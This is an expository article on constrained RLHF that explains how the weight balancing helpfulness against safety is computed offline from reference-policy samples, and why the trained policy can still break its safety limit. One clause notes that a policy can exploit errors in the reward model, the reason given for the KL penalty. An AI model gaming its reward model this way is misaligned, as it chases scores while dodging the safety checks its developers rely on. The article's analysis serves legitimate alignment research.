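# Whether trade-off weights estimated offline still satisfy safety constraints after the policy shifts

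## Safety constraints, trade-off weights and policy shift

Developers usually want an AI system to do its task well and safely, but these aims often conflict. For example, a chatbot that refuses every request is safe but useless. Developers commonly balance the two aims with a single number, the trade-off weight, which sets how much safety counts relative to reward in the quantity that training maximises. Some methods compute this weight in advance from a fixed set of sample outputs. Training then changes the system's outputs, so the samples no longer represent them, and it is unclear whether the finished system still meets its safety requirement.

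A policy, here usually a neural network, assigns a probability to each possible output in each situation. For a language model, the situation is a prompt and the output is a response. The reference policy is the model before safety training, and the trade-off weight is estimated from its samples.

### The constrained problem

The mathematics is older than language models. A Markov decision process is a model of step-by-step decisions in which each action earns a reward and influences the next situation, and the constrained version adds costs that must stay below a ceiling. Latham and Moharrami (2026), in *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles*, trace the idea to 1970. Eitan Altman's book *Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (1999) gave it a unified treatment, for problems in which, as its publisher Routledge puts it, a single controller has several objectives, such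 as short delays and high throughput. The approach reached language models when Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, combined it with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model against scores learned from people's judgements. The formulation is still current: *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) restates it almost unchanged. With a safety score in place of a cost, it reads:

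maximise E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

subject to E[g(x, y)] ≥ b

Here x is a prompt from a fixed distribution, y is a response from the policy π, and E is the average over both. The reward r measures helpfulness. The safety score g is higher for safer responses, and the limit b is the lowest average safety score the developer accepts. The remaining term, the KL penalty, keeps π near the reference policy π_ref. Dai and colleagues, like work on control tasks, instead use a cost, where lower is safer and the average must stay under a maximum. Reversing the sign turns one form into the other. A violation is the amount by which a policy's true average misses the limit.

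### What a limit on an average allows

Dai and colleagues first require that no response to any prompt have a cost above zero. This is hard to guarantee for all possible responses with reinforcement learning, so they relax it to a requirement on the average cost, with an adjustable constant that makes the requirement stricter or looser.

The relaxation lets very safe responses offset unsafe ones. Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, call this "safety compensation" and give a two-prompt example. One response has a cost of −10 and the other a cost of +5. The average is −2.5, which satisfies a limit of zero even though the second response is unsafe. They also fine-tuned a language model whose average cost was already below the limit although nearly half of its prompt-response pairs were unsafe.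 Training against the average limit did not make that model any safer, as the formula predicts, because the model already satisfied the constraint.

Some methods set stricter limits than a cap on average cost. Peng and colleagues count only the part of each cost above zero, so that extra safety on one prompt cannot offset a shortfall on another. *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) compares the whole distribution of costs with that of the reference policy, quantile by quantile, because the average can be acceptable even when rare outputs are very bad. Neither method guarantees that every output is safe, and Peng and colleagues concede that it may be impossible to find a policy whose outputs are all safe. Methods that compute the weight offline mostly constrain only the average, so a policy with zero violation may still produce harmful text every time it receives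 certain prompts.

### Score models and the KL penalty

People can't grade every response during training, so developers train score models to do it. Annotators compare two responses to the same prompt and pick the more helpful or the safer one. The usual assumption, the Bradley–Terry model, is that they prefer y₁ to y₀ with probability σ(g(x, y₁) − g(x, y₀)), where g(x, y) is the score of response y to prompt x and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Under this model, annotators choose the higher-scoring response about 73% of the time when the scores differ by 1, and about 88% of the time when they differ by 2.

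Comparisons reveal only differences between scores, so a safety limit that requires an average score of at least b has no meaning until the zero point is fixed. Latham and Moharrami point out that adding a constant to all the scores for a prompt changes the average but none of the predicted preferences. Dai and colleagues fix the zero point with extra labels. Their annotators also mark each response as safe or unsafe, checking it against 14 categories of harm, and the cost model learns to put the boundary between the two groups at zero. Huang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization*, instead require the trained policy's average score to exceed the reference policy's by a margin, which cancels the unknown constant. This ensures only improvement over the reference, so if the reference is very unsafe, a policy can meet the full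 margin and still be unsafe.

The KL penalty is based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. For each prompt, it is the average of ln(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) over the trained policy's responses, and it is zero when π and π_ref agree. A response that has become twice as likely contributes ln 2, about 0.69, and multiplying by the penalty strength β converts this into units of reward. Chittepu and colleagues give the usual reasons for the penalty, which are to preserve language quality and to stop the policy from exploiting errors in the reward model. The penalty is also useful when a weight is computed offline, because a larger β keeps the policy closer to the model that produced the data.

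### The multiplier as the price of safety

The standard way to solve a constrained problem is to fold the limit into the objective. The result is the Lagrangian:

L(π, λ) = E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref) + λ · (E[g(x, y)] − b)

Here λ ≥ 0 is the Lagrange multiplier. For a fixed λ, the term λb is constant, so maximising L over policies amounts to ordinary RLHF with r + λg as the reward. Knowing λ beforehand is therefore useful in practice, because existing training software can then solve the constrained problem.

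The multiplier λ is the amount of reward lost for each extra unit of safety required. Suppose a prompt has two possible answers, a full one with reward 3 and safety score 0, and a cautious one with reward 1 and safety score 1. A policy that gives the cautious answer with probability p has an average reward of 3 − 2p and an average safety score of p. If the average safety score must be at least 0.8, the best choice is p = 0.8, leaving out the KL penalty for now. Raising that limit by 0.1 lowers the average reward by 0.2, so λ is 2. The lecture notes *Shadow Prices and Lagrangian Duality* illustrate the same idea with a firm's raw materials, where the multiplier on a material is the most the firm would pay for one more unit of it.

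Boyd and Vandenberghe's *Convex Optimization* describes two further properties of the multiplier λ. If the best policy satisfies the limit with room to spare, λ is zero, because tightening the limit slightly would not worsen the objective. The multiplier also measures the trade-off only near the current limit. Tightening the limit by an amount u worsens the optimal objective value by at least λu, and may worsen it by much more when u is large.

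The example also shows why the KL penalty matters to the multiplier. Without it, both answers have a weighted score of 3 at λ = 2, so every mixture of them is equally good and the weight does not single out p = 0.8. At λ = 1.9 the best policy always gives the full answer, which violates the constraint by 0.8, and at λ = 2.1 it always gives the cautious one. With the penalty, the objective is strictly concave, so each λ has exactly one best policy and the probabilities change gradually with λ. A small error in λ then causes a small error in safety, at least when β is not tiny.

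Huang and colleagues also assume strict feasibility, meaning that some policy exceeds the limit by some margin. Under that assumption, the policy that maximises the Lagrangian with the right λ also solves the constrained problem, but this is not guaranteed for an arbitrary λ. The right λ depends on the limit, scores, prompts, reference policy and β, so a change to any of these can change it.

### Multipliers and mixing weights

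A multiplier λ follows from a limit b that someone has set. Many training recipes instead use a trade-off weight that isn't derived from any limit. A developer chooses this weight or fits it to data for some other purpose.

*Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) describes an OpenAI method in which a language model grades each response on simple propositions, such as whether it contains an apology or judgemental language. The total reward is the helpfulness score plus a weighted sum of those grades. Mu and colleagues fit the weights on about 6,700 prompts with four synthetic responses each, so that the total reward ranks the responses correctly. When the model should refuse a request, for instance, a polite refusal should outrank a preachy one, and both should outrank compliance. The fit penalises pairs that are in the wrong order or scored too close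 together, but it includes no target for how often the trained model may produce unsafe text. Human evaluators later found that 97.3% of the model's responses were free of disallowed content. This was a good result, but the developers could measure it only after training the model.

*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes a later OpenAI method, used in GPT-5, that has no trade-off weight. It multiplies a helpfulness score by a safety score, each between 0 and 1, so the trade-off between them varies from response to response. An extra 0.1 of safety adds 0.08 to the reward when helpfulness is 0.8, but only 0.02 when helpfulness is 0.2.

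Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment of Large Language Models with Constrained Learning*, object that hand-picked weights don't guarantee that a requirement is met. That is true, but a mixing weight also sets no limit on its own, so someone has to specify one before a shift in the policy can violate it. Nobody can tell from the weight alone how it was chosen, since a weight of 0.75 affects training in the same way whether a developer solved for it or guessed it.

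### Offline data, intended shift and later drift

The data used to update the multiplier λ can come from the policy being trained or from an older one. Dai and colleagues alternate between updating the policy and updating λ, using responses from the current policy for each update of λ. If the responses become more harmful, λ rises soon afterwards. According to Huang and colleagues, such alternating schemes require a lot of computation and are often unstable.

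Offline methods collect responses from the reference policy once and draw no more. Latham and Moharrami use only a fixed batch of response pairs and people's preferences between them. Huang and colleagues work offline because reusing stored scores takes far less computation than training a new language model for every trial value of λ. They search for λ without training any model by using a closed-form expression for the dual function, which gives the best value of the weighted objective at each λ. Zhang and colleagues instead train a policy at one value of λ, sample from it, adjust λ and train again.

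Training is meant to move the policy away from the reference policy that produced the offline data. If the reference policy's average safety score is below the required minimum b, any policy that meets the requirement has to respond differently. The offline calculation accounts for this shift, though perhaps inaccurately, by using the reference samples to estimate how a policy that puts more weight on safe responses would score.

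That allowance does not cover later drift. Users may send prompts unlike those in the training set, or developers may retrain the model for an unrelated reason. Mu and colleagues describe a chatbot that its developers fine-tune periodically to match an updated specification, and they warn that safety data can become outdated as guidelines and users' behaviour change. New prompts can cause a violation even if the model stays the same. For example, a policy might average +2 on ordinary prompts and −3 on hazardous ones, under a constraint that the overall average be at least zero. If one prompt in ten is hazardous, the average is 1.5, but if half are, it is −0.5, which violates the constraint.

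### Four links from data to behaviour

Four links connect the stored samples to the behaviour that users see: the estimated multiplier, the score models, the trained network and the conditions of use. Any one of them can fail while the other three hold.

The right multiplier depends on averages over all the responses a policy could give, but an offline method must estimate it from a finite sample. If the estimate is too low, training gives safety too little weight and the policy violates the safety constraint, even with perfect score models and perfect training.

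If the score models are wrong, the policy can fall short of the true safety constraint even when the multiplier is exactly right for their scores. Huang and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, this shortfall is at most proportional to the safety model's error. But they measure that error on responses from the reference policy, so the result is less reassuring the further the trained policy moves from those responses.

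The theory selects the best policy among all possible probability distributions, whereas training adjusts the parameters of one network. Zhang and colleagues stress that a multiplier that is optimal in theory need not yield an optimal policy for the network. Their bound depends on how closely the network can approximate an arbitrary policy, and they expect large models to do this well. That is plausible, but training may not find a good policy even if the network can represent one.

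Latham and Moharrami state that their guarantee concerns an average over one distribution of prompts and is "not a per-prompt, per-response, or distribution-shift guarantee". They say that even extending it from a finite set of prompts to the wider population behind that set needs a separate analysis.

Errors in different links can also cancel out. A multiplier that is too high can offset a safety model that rates harmful responses as too safe, so the policy meets the limit by luck. Passing a safety test is therefore weak evidence that every link is accurate, and a failure doesn't show which link is at fault.

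## How a weight is computed before training

Huang and colleagues compute the multiplier λ from one batch of scored samples and then train the language model once. They can do this because the KL penalty gives the best policy for any λ an exact formula in terms of the reference policy. A developer can therefore estimate how safe that policy would be without training it.

### The reweighted policy

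Take one prompt x and one value of λ. Let h(x, y) = g(x, y) − b be the amount by which a response's safety score exceeds the required average. In the version that Huang and colleagues use, b is the reference policy's own average plus a chosen margin m. The policy that maximises the Lagrangian on this prompt is

π_λ(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp((r(x, y) + λh(x, y)) / β) / Z_λ(x)

The reweighting multiplies each response's reference probability by a factor that grows with its combined score r + λh. The normaliser Z_λ(x) is the average of those factors over the reference policy's responses, and dividing by it makes the probabilities sum to one. A smaller penalty strength β makes the reweighting stronger. If one response's combined score is 1 higher than another's, its odds relative to the other rise by a factor of about 2.7 when β = 1 and about 22,000 when β = 0.1.

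To see why no other policy does better, solve the formula for the combined score, which gives r + λh = β ln(π_λ/π_ref) + β ln Z_λ. Substituting this into the Lagrangian of an arbitrary policy π gives

E_π[r + λh] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref) = β ln Z_λ(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π_λ)

On the right-hand side, π appears only in the KL term. That term is never negative, and it is zero only when π equals π_λ. So π_λ is the unique best policy for this λ, and its value is β ln Z_λ(x). Averaging over prompts gives the dual function:

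D(λ) = β · E_x[ln Z_λ(x)]

Since Z_λ(x) is an average over the reference policy's responses, samples from that policy are enough to estimate D at any λ.

### From the dual function to the multiplier

For every λ ≥ 0, D(λ) is an upper bound on the best value that the constrained problem allows. A policy that meets the safety limit has E[h] ≥ 0, so adding λE[h] cannot lower its score, and D(λ) is the highest score of any policy. The right multiplier is the λ that gives the lowest upper bound.

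The slope of D shows where that lowest point is. Differentiating β ln Z_λ with respect to λ gives the average of h under the reweighted policy, so

D′(λ) = E_{π_λ}[g] − b

If the slope of the dual function is negative, the reweighted policy is less safe than required and λ has to rise. If it is positive, the policy is safer than required and λ can fall. The dual function is convex, so its slope never decreases as λ grows. This lets *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* use binary search, halving the interval at each step according to the sign of the slope.

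Where the slope is zero, π_λ has exactly the required average safety. The term λE[h] is then zero, so D(λ) equals the ordinary objective of a policy that meets the limit. Since D(λ) is also an upper bound on the objective of every such policy, π_λ is optimal among them. This equality between the lowest value of D and the constrained optimum is called strong duality, and it lets a search over the single number λ replace a search over policies. If the slope is already zero or positive at λ = 0, training for reward alone meets the limit and the multiplier is zero.

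The slope depends on the average safety of π_λ, the policy that training aims for, not of π_ref, the policy that produced the samples. The multiplier therefore already accounts for the shift the developers intend.

### An example with three responses

Suppose the reference policy gives three responses to a prompt with equal probability. A full answer has reward 2 and safety −1, a partial answer has reward 1 and safety 0, and a refusal has reward 0 and safety 1. The reference policy's average safety is 0, the limit is 0.5, and β = 1. The table shows the reweighted policy at four values of λ.

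| λ | Full answer | Partial answer | Refusal | Average safety | D(λ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 | −0.58 | 1.31 |
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| 1.834 | 0.12 | 0.27 | 0.62 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| 3 | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.54 |

The substitution u = exp(λ − 1) lets us solve for the right multiplier exactly. The three responses then have weights in the ratio 1/u : 1 : u, and the average safety is (u − 1/u) / (u + 1 + 1/u). Setting this to 0.5 gives u² − u − 3 = 0, so u ≈ 2.303 and λ = 1 + ln u ≈ 1.834. The resulting policy has an average reward of 0.5 and a KL divergence of about 0.197 from the reference policy, so its objective is about 0.303. This matches the minimum of D, as strong duality requires.

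The calculation has to use the reweighted policy because training for reward makes the full answer more likely, which lowers average safety. In the row for λ = 0, average safety is −0.58, about 1.08 below the limit. The reference policy is only 0.5 below it, so a developer who measured only that policy would underestimate the correction needed. At λ = 1, the safety term cancels the effect of the reward, so the policy matches the reference policy and is still 0.5 below the limit.

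The example also shows why strict feasibility is needed. If the limit were 1, only a policy that always refused would satisfy it. No finite λ gives the other two answers zero probability, so D would keep falling as λ grew, without reaching a minimum. Wachi, Tran and colleagues (2024), in *Stepwise Alignment for Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization*, argue that strict feasibility is easy to achieve with language models, because a policy that declines anything potentially unsafe is usually safer than the constraint requires, even if it is unhelpful.

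Such a policy also gives an upper bound for the search. Latham and Moharrami prove that the right multiplier is at most D(0) minus the cautious policy's objective, all divided by the amount by which that policy exceeds the limit. In the example, a policy that always refuses has an objective of −ln 3, about −1.10, and exceeds the limit by 0.5. The multiplier is therefore at most (1.31 + 1.10) / 0.5, or about 4.8. This is well above the true value of 1.834, but it adds only a step or two to a binary search.

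### How an error in λ changes safety

Raising λ slightly makes some responses more likely and others less likely. Differentiating the formula for π_λ shows that each response's probability changes at the rate π_λ(y|x) · (g(x, y) − ḡ(x)) / β, where ḡ(x) is the policy's average safety score on that prompt. Responses that are safer than this average become more likely. Multiplying these rates by the safety scores and adding them up gives the sensitivity of average safety to λ:

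d E_{π_λ}[g] / dλ = E_x[Var_{π_λ}(g)] / β

The variance is measured among responses to the same prompt, not across prompts. If every response to a prompt is equally safe, changing λ cannot make the policy safer on that prompt. When there are several safety limits, each has its own multiplier. Raising one multiplier also changes the average score for each other limit, at a rate equal to the within-prompt covariance of the two scores divided by β.

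In the example, the variance at the right multiplier is about 0.48, so with β = 1 the average safety changes by 0.48 for each unit of λ. Reward and safety add up to 1 for every response, so the probabilities depend only on (λ − 1)/β, and the same three probabilities meet the limit when β is 0.1. The right multiplier then becomes 1 + 0.1 × 0.834, or about 1.083, and the sensitivity is ten times higher, at 4.8.

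Suppose the estimate of λ is 7.7% too low. With β = 1, the estimate is 1.693 instead of 1.834, the average safety is 0.43, and the violation is about 0.07. With β = 0.1, the estimate is 1.000 instead of 1.083. All three responses then have the same combined score, so the trained policy is identical to the reference policy, with no safety improvement and a violation of 0.5.

The sensitivity formula is exact only for very small errors. At β = 0.1 it predicts a violation of 0.40, which is too low because the variance rises from 0.48 to 0.67 as the three probabilities become equal. Latham and Moharrami give a limit that holds for errors of any size. The variance of a score is never more than a quarter of its squared range, so average safety can't change faster than the average squared range divided by 4β. In the example, this limit is 1 per unit of λ when β = 1, and 10 when β = 0.1. A developer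 can compute this limit from the safety scores before training and use it to determine how accurate the multiplier has to be.

The effect of β depends on the scale of the scores. If a developer doubles every reward and safety score, along with β and the limit, the policy doesn't change. A value such as 0.1 is therefore large or small only relative to the differences in score between responses to the same prompt.

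### MoCAN: calculating with score models

Huang and colleagues derive two algorithms from this theory. One, MoCAN (model-based constrained alignment via dualization), is for developers who already have a reward model and a safety model. In the experiments, the reference policy is a reproduction of Alpaca-7B, a small chatbot that gives both harmless and unsafe answers. Huang and colleagues draw 128 responses from it to each of 1,000 prompts and score all 128,000 with the reward and cost models from Safe RLHF, reversing the sign of the cost to get a safety score.

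They then search for λ using only those stored scores. For a trial value of λ, each of the 128 responses to a prompt gets a weight proportional to exp((r + λg)/β), and the weights for the prompt sum to one. The weighted average of the safety scores estimates how safe the reweighted policy would be on that prompt. Averaging over the prompts and subtracting the requirement b estimates the slope of the dual function. Each step of the search moves λ a short distance against the slope, keeping it at or above zero. Using a finite number of responses biases the estimate somewhat, but the bias shrinks as the number grows. The same scores can be reused for any other margin or value of β, so trying a new requirement takes almost no extra computation.

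The last stage is an ordinary training run with r + λg as the reward. MoCAN uses direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a policy on pairs of responses in which one is marked as preferred, without a reinforcement-learning stage. A program marks each pair by computing both combined scores and choosing the preferred response at random, with the probabilities that the Bradley–Terry model assigns to those scores. DPO then adjusts the network until the difference in β ln(π/π_ref) between two responses is close to the difference in their combined scores. For π_λ these differences are exactly equal, because both responses have the same normaliser, which cancels. With enough data and a network able to represent any policy, the result would be π_λ.

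Each training run took about 15 hours on a single 48-gigabyte graphics card. Huang and colleagues estimate that this is at least a quarter less time than earlier constrained methods took. The comparison is rough, since the runs used different hardware and two of the three earlier papers didn't report their running times.

The safety levels that MoCAN predicts for this model follow the same pattern as those in the three-response example. At λ = 0.1, the predicted average safety is 1.4 points below the reference policy's, because the reward still dominates. It reaches the reference policy's level only at a λ of about 0.35. The prediction is also much more sensitive to λ at low values than at high ones. Between λ = 0.35 and λ = 0.50 it rises by 1.1 points, or about 7.4 per unit of λ, while between 1.25 and 2.0 it rises by only 1.1 per unit. An error of 0.05 in λ would therefore change the predicted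 safety by nearly 0.4 points in the first interval but by less than 0.1 in the second.

### PECAN: calculating without score models

PECAN, short for preference-based constrained alignment via dualization, is for developers who have people's comparisons of responses but no score models. It starts by training two models with DPO, one on comparisons of helpfulness and one on comparisons of safety. Call them π_r and π_g. If the training works perfectly, each is the reweighted policy for its own score, so the formula for that policy also works in reverse:

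g(x, y) = β ln(π_g(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) + a constant for the prompt

The safety score of a response is β times the logarithm of the factor by which safety training changed its probability, plus an unknown constant. The reward is computed from π_r in the same way. The unknown constants cancel because the safety limit is a margin over the reference policy's average safety score.

The program next samples responses from the reference policy and records the log-probability of each one under all three models. It then finds the λ that minimises

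E_x[ln E_{π_ref}[exp(ln(π_r/π_ref) + λ · (ln(π_g/π_ref) + d − m/β))]]

Here m is the required margin and d is the KL divergence of π_ref from π_g, which the same samples can estimate. The formula includes d because the margin is measured from the average of ln(π_g/π_ref) over the reference policy's responses, which is −d. PECAN's target policy is proportional to π_r · (π_g/π_ref)^λ. For example, if safety training doubled the probability of a response and λ is 2, the response's probability under the helpful model is multiplied by four before normalisation.

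The two starting models can use a different β from the final run, as long as their β values are known. Huang and colleagues trained both models at 0.1 and ran PECAN at both 0.025 and 0.1. At 0.025, the log-ratios have to be multiplied by four. A developer could use models that someone else has already aligned in the same way.

PECAN did slightly worse than MoCAN when GPT-4 Turbo compared responses for helpfulness and safety. Huang and colleagues attribute this mainly to the starting models, whose log-probabilities predicted people's preferences less reliably than the score models did. Such errors also affect the safety limit, because its margin is measured in log-ratios. If safety training made every log-ratio twice as large as it should be, a policy calculated to meet the margin would have only half the required improvement. Huang and colleagues did not test whether models trained with PECAN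 met their margins, because the method has no safety scores to test them with.

### Using the multiplier without training

*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* computes λ from the same dual function but does not change the model's parameters. One way to apply λ is best-of-N sampling, in which the model writes N complete responses and the system returns the one with the highest r − λc, where c is the cost. According to the paper, λ keeps its exact meaning for methods of this kind. That seems too strong, because returning the top response out of N is not the same as drawing a response from π_λ, and N, which does not appear in the dual function, affects how far the outputs move from the reference policy's.

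Other decoding methods adjust the probability of each token (a word or part of a word) as the model writes. The paper calls λ a heuristic for these methods. Computing exact token probabilities under π_λ would require summing over every possible continuation of the text, and there are too many to do this.

### Stepwise alignment

Wachi and colleagues' method, SACPO, reaches the same reweighted policy in two training runs, because exp((r + λg)/β) equals exp(r/β) times exp(λg/β). The first run trains the model for reward with penalty strength β. The second uses the resulting model as its reference policy and trains it for safety with penalty strength β/λ. In the three-response example with β = 1, the first run gives the probabilities in the row for λ = 0, which are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The second run, with a penalty strength of 1/1.834, or about 0.55, changes them to 0.12, 0.27 and 0.62, exactly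 as a single run on the combined score would.

Splitting the training lets the two runs use different datasets and algorithms, and neither run needs a score model. In theory their order doesn't matter, and in the experiments both orders mostly gave comparable models. There were some clear differences, which Wachi and colleagues suspect come from the limits of the network or from imperfect optimisation. Huang and colleagues and Latham and Moharrami extend the dual calculation to other measures of distance between policies, but SACPO's split depends on the KL penalty, because only KL produces the exponential that SACPO splits in two.

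SACPO's second run needs a value for β/λ, but the method has no step that computes one. Wachi and colleagues call the choice of λ an unresolved issue. They decided against updating it during training because that would require training the model repeatedly and relying on noisy safety measurements. Instead, they fixed β, tried a wide range of β/λ values, and had GPT-4 compare the resulting models with the original for helpfulness and safety. The λ in these models is therefore a mixing weight, although the method's theory treats it as a multiplier.

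A variant called P-SACPO reduces the number of training runs. It trains one overcautious model with λ set deliberately too high, then averages its parameters with those of the model trained only for reward. Wachi and colleagues tried giving the overcautious model a share of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75. In theory, averaging the log-probabilities of two policies gives exactly the policy for the average of their multipliers, because ln π_λ is linear in λ apart from the normaliser. Averaging parameters has no such exact relationship to λ, so the developer can't tell which multiplier a given share corresponds to and has to measure the merged model's safety.

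A developer who has score models could avoid this search by computing λ with the first stage of MoCAN and using it in SACPO's second run. That would give up one of SACPO's advantages, not needing score models.

### Which methods need the multiplier in advance

Wei, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Efficient Direct Primal-Dual Optimization for Constrained Preference Learning*, criticise SACPO for assuming that the developer already knows the right multiplier, and note that SACPO's guarantees weaken as the multiplier used gets further from the right one. Their method, PD-DPO, also starts with a model trained for reward, like SACPO, and its second stage accepts any positive λ.

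The reference policy cancels out of the second-stage loss that Wei and colleagues derive for PD-DPO, leaving the DPO loss that SACPO uses, with the same penalty strength β/λ. Both losses therefore lead to the best policy for any given positive λ. If λ is too low, that policy violates the limit, and if λ is too high, it meets the limit but sacrifices more reward than necessary. PD-DPO can adjust λ between rounds of training, using safety labels on old responses, whereas SACPO keeps it fixed. Wei and colleagues also tested PD-DPO with λ fixed at 1, 2, 3 and 4, and in that form it needs the right λ in advance, just as SACPO does.

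*Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment* (2023) presents MODPO, a method that also fixes its weights before training. It trains a separate model for each set of weights, which gives the developer a range of models that trade off the objectives differently. The developer doesn't need to know a multiplier, but has to train all of these models and then measure each one to find out which are safe enough.

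Liu, Zheng and Sun (2024), in *Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Direct Preference Optimization*, start with an arbitrary λ, relabel the response pairs according to r − λc, train a model on them with DPO, and estimate its average cost. They use that estimate to adjust λ and train again. Huang and colleagues object that this update rule allows λ to become negative, which would reward harmful responses. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, the best λ was 0.4. On 2,000 test prompts, the model trained with it had an average cost of −0.58, just inside the limit of zero, and an average reward of 4.26. With λ = 1, the average cost was much lower, at −9.47, but the average reward also fell, to 2.90.

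## Why the right weight can still give a policy that breaks the limit

A trained policy can break the safety limit even if the developer has unlimited samples, perfect score models and exactly the right multiplier λ. Several policies may maximise the weighted objective at that λ, and some of them may be unsafe. The network may also be unable to represent the theoretically optimal policy, or training may stop before reaching it.

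### Ties without the KL penalty

In the three-response example, the combined score r + λg is 2 − λ for the full answer, 1 for the partial answer and λ for the refusal. Without the KL penalty, the best policy always gives the response with the highest combined score, which is the full answer when λ is below 1 and the refusal when λ is above 1. At λ = 1, all three responses score 1.

Reward and safety add up to 1 for every response, so raising average safety by one unit lowers average reward by one unit. The right multiplier is therefore 1 for every required average strictly between −1 and 1. A lax limit of −0.9 and a strict limit of 0.9 have the same multiplier, although they need very different policies.

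With a limit of 0.5, the highest reward a policy within the limit can earn is 0.5. A policy can earn this by refusing 75% of the time and otherwise giving the full answer, or by refusing half the time and otherwise giving the partial answer. Both policies maximise the weighted objective at λ = 1, but so does a policy that always gives the full answer and exceeds the limit by 1.5. At this weight, the objective has the same value for every policy, so it gives training no signal about which one to choose.

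Strong duality still holds. The dual function is D(λ) = max(2 − λ, 1, λ) − 0.5λ, which falls with slope −1.5 until λ = 1 and then rises with slope 0.5. Its minimum is 0.5, the reward of the best safe policy. Without the KL penalty, D has a kink at this minimum instead of a single slope, and the policies tied there range from 1.5 below the limit to 0.5 above it. An offline calculation would therefore find the right multiplier and optimal value without identifying a policy.

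### When the best policy has to randomise

Such ties are common in constrained decision processes. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (Szepesvári, 2020) gives an example with two states, left and right. An agent in the left state can stay, which scores 0 on both reward and safety, or move right, which scores 1 on reward and −1 on safety. An agent that starts in the right state stays there and scores 1 on both. Only the first step counts, and the average safety score must be at least zero.

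If the agent starts on the left 80% of the time, the best policy stays there with probability 0.75. It meets the limit exactly and earns an average reward of 0.4. A deterministic policy, which always takes the same action in a given state, can meet the limit only by always staying, which earns 0.2. The right multiplier is 1, which makes moving and staying equally good. The right multiplier is also 1 if the agent starts on the left 60% of the time, although the best probability of staying is then one third.

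Szepesvári uses the example to show that finding the right multiplier and then solving an ordinary problem with the weighted reward does not always solve the constrained problem. An ordinary decision process always has a deterministic optimal policy, so if this method always worked, every constrained problem would have one too, and the one in this example does not. He compares the situation to rock-paper-scissors. Against an opponent who picks each move equally often, every strategy has the same expected winnings, but only an even mix is safe if the opponent adapts. Similarly, the value of the policy that solves the constrained problem would stay the same even if someone chose λ again in response to that policy.

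Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021), in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, describe a monitoring task with the same difficulty. An agent has to spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions and as much of the rest as possible at a base. From the base it must go to one of the regions, and from a region it can stay or return. Choosing evenly between the available moves solves the task. No pair of weights on the two regions singles out that policy:

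- If both weights are below 1, the agent returns to the base whenever it can and spends only half its time in the regions, not the required two thirds.
- If one weight is above 1 and is the larger of the two, the agent stays in that region permanently.
- If both weights are 1, every policy ties.

They prove that each solution of the constrained problem maximises the weighted objective at the right multiplier. But a policy that maximises the weighted objective is guaranteed to solve the constrained problem only if it is the sole maximiser. *Reward is enough for convex MDPs* (Zahavy, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2021) shows that the same difficulty arises for a wider class of goals, including constrained ones, which no fixed reward for states and actions can express.

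Little randomness is needed. Szepesvári cites a result from Altman's book that a problem with n limits has an optimal policy that randomises in at most n states. He adds that randomness can be hard to justify to users, because it raises questions of accountability and reproducibility.

Language models sample their responses, but developers can set them to favour the most probable output, which changes the average. In the three-response example with β = 1 and a limit of −0.5, the right policy gives the full answer 62% of the time and meets the limit. Always returning that policy's most probable response would give the full answer every time and violate the limit by 0.5.

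### Averaging policies and adding λ to the state

One way to break a tie is to let λ vary and average the resulting policies. In the three-response example without the KL penalty, suppose λ rises after a safety shortfall and falls after a surplus. Then λ will move back and forth across 1, and the policy will switch between full answers and refusals. Over time, the policy will give about one full answer for every three refusals, and average safety will be 0.5.

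Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs*, point out that deploying such a mixture requires the developer to store every intermediate policy, and that the guarantee holds only on average over the random choice among them. The overall average meets the limit if the system chooses again for each prompt, but if the developer chooses once and releases that policy, there is a 25% chance in this example that it always gives the full answer. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues add that it is difficult to find a single network that reproduces the average, because the average is over the policies' probabilities, not their parameters.

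Their solution is to train one policy that receives λ as part of its state and learns the best behaviour for each value. While the system is in use, λ rises whenever the recent average is below a requirement and falls whenever it is above. λ therefore tracks the accumulated shortfall, and the policy switches behaviour when λ gets too high.

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, the long-run averages meet every requirement with probability one. In a simulation with four regions that required 20%, 15%, 10% and 5% of the agent's time, all 100 runs of 200,000 steps met the requirements. But the guarantee allows temporary violations, and it does not apply to the policy at any single λ. The method also needs accurate safety measurements during use, so it doesn't help when a developer computes the weight once and never updates it.

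Later work keeps a similar record but uses it differently. *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (2026) contrasts two designs. The earlier one, by Sootla and colleagues, sets the reward to minus infinity once the record shows a violation, aiming to almost never violate the limit. The newer one uses a bounded penalty, which makes it possible to prove bounds on both lost reward and total violation.

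### Breaking ties with a penalty

Adding a regularisation term, such as the KL penalty, to the objective removes the tie directly. Lu and colleagues use an entropy bonus of strength τ, which rewards a policy for spreading its probability over several actions. If the reference policy is uniform, as in the three-response example, this bonus is equivalent to a KL penalty. Each λ then has a single best policy, which can be random.

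Their analysis also shows that if the dual function at the chosen λ is Δ above its minimum, the violation is at most proportional to √(Δ/τ). The loss of reward has a bound of the same form plus a term proportional to τ. A weak bonus (small τ) therefore gives up little reward but makes safety more sensitive to errors in λ, as a small β does.

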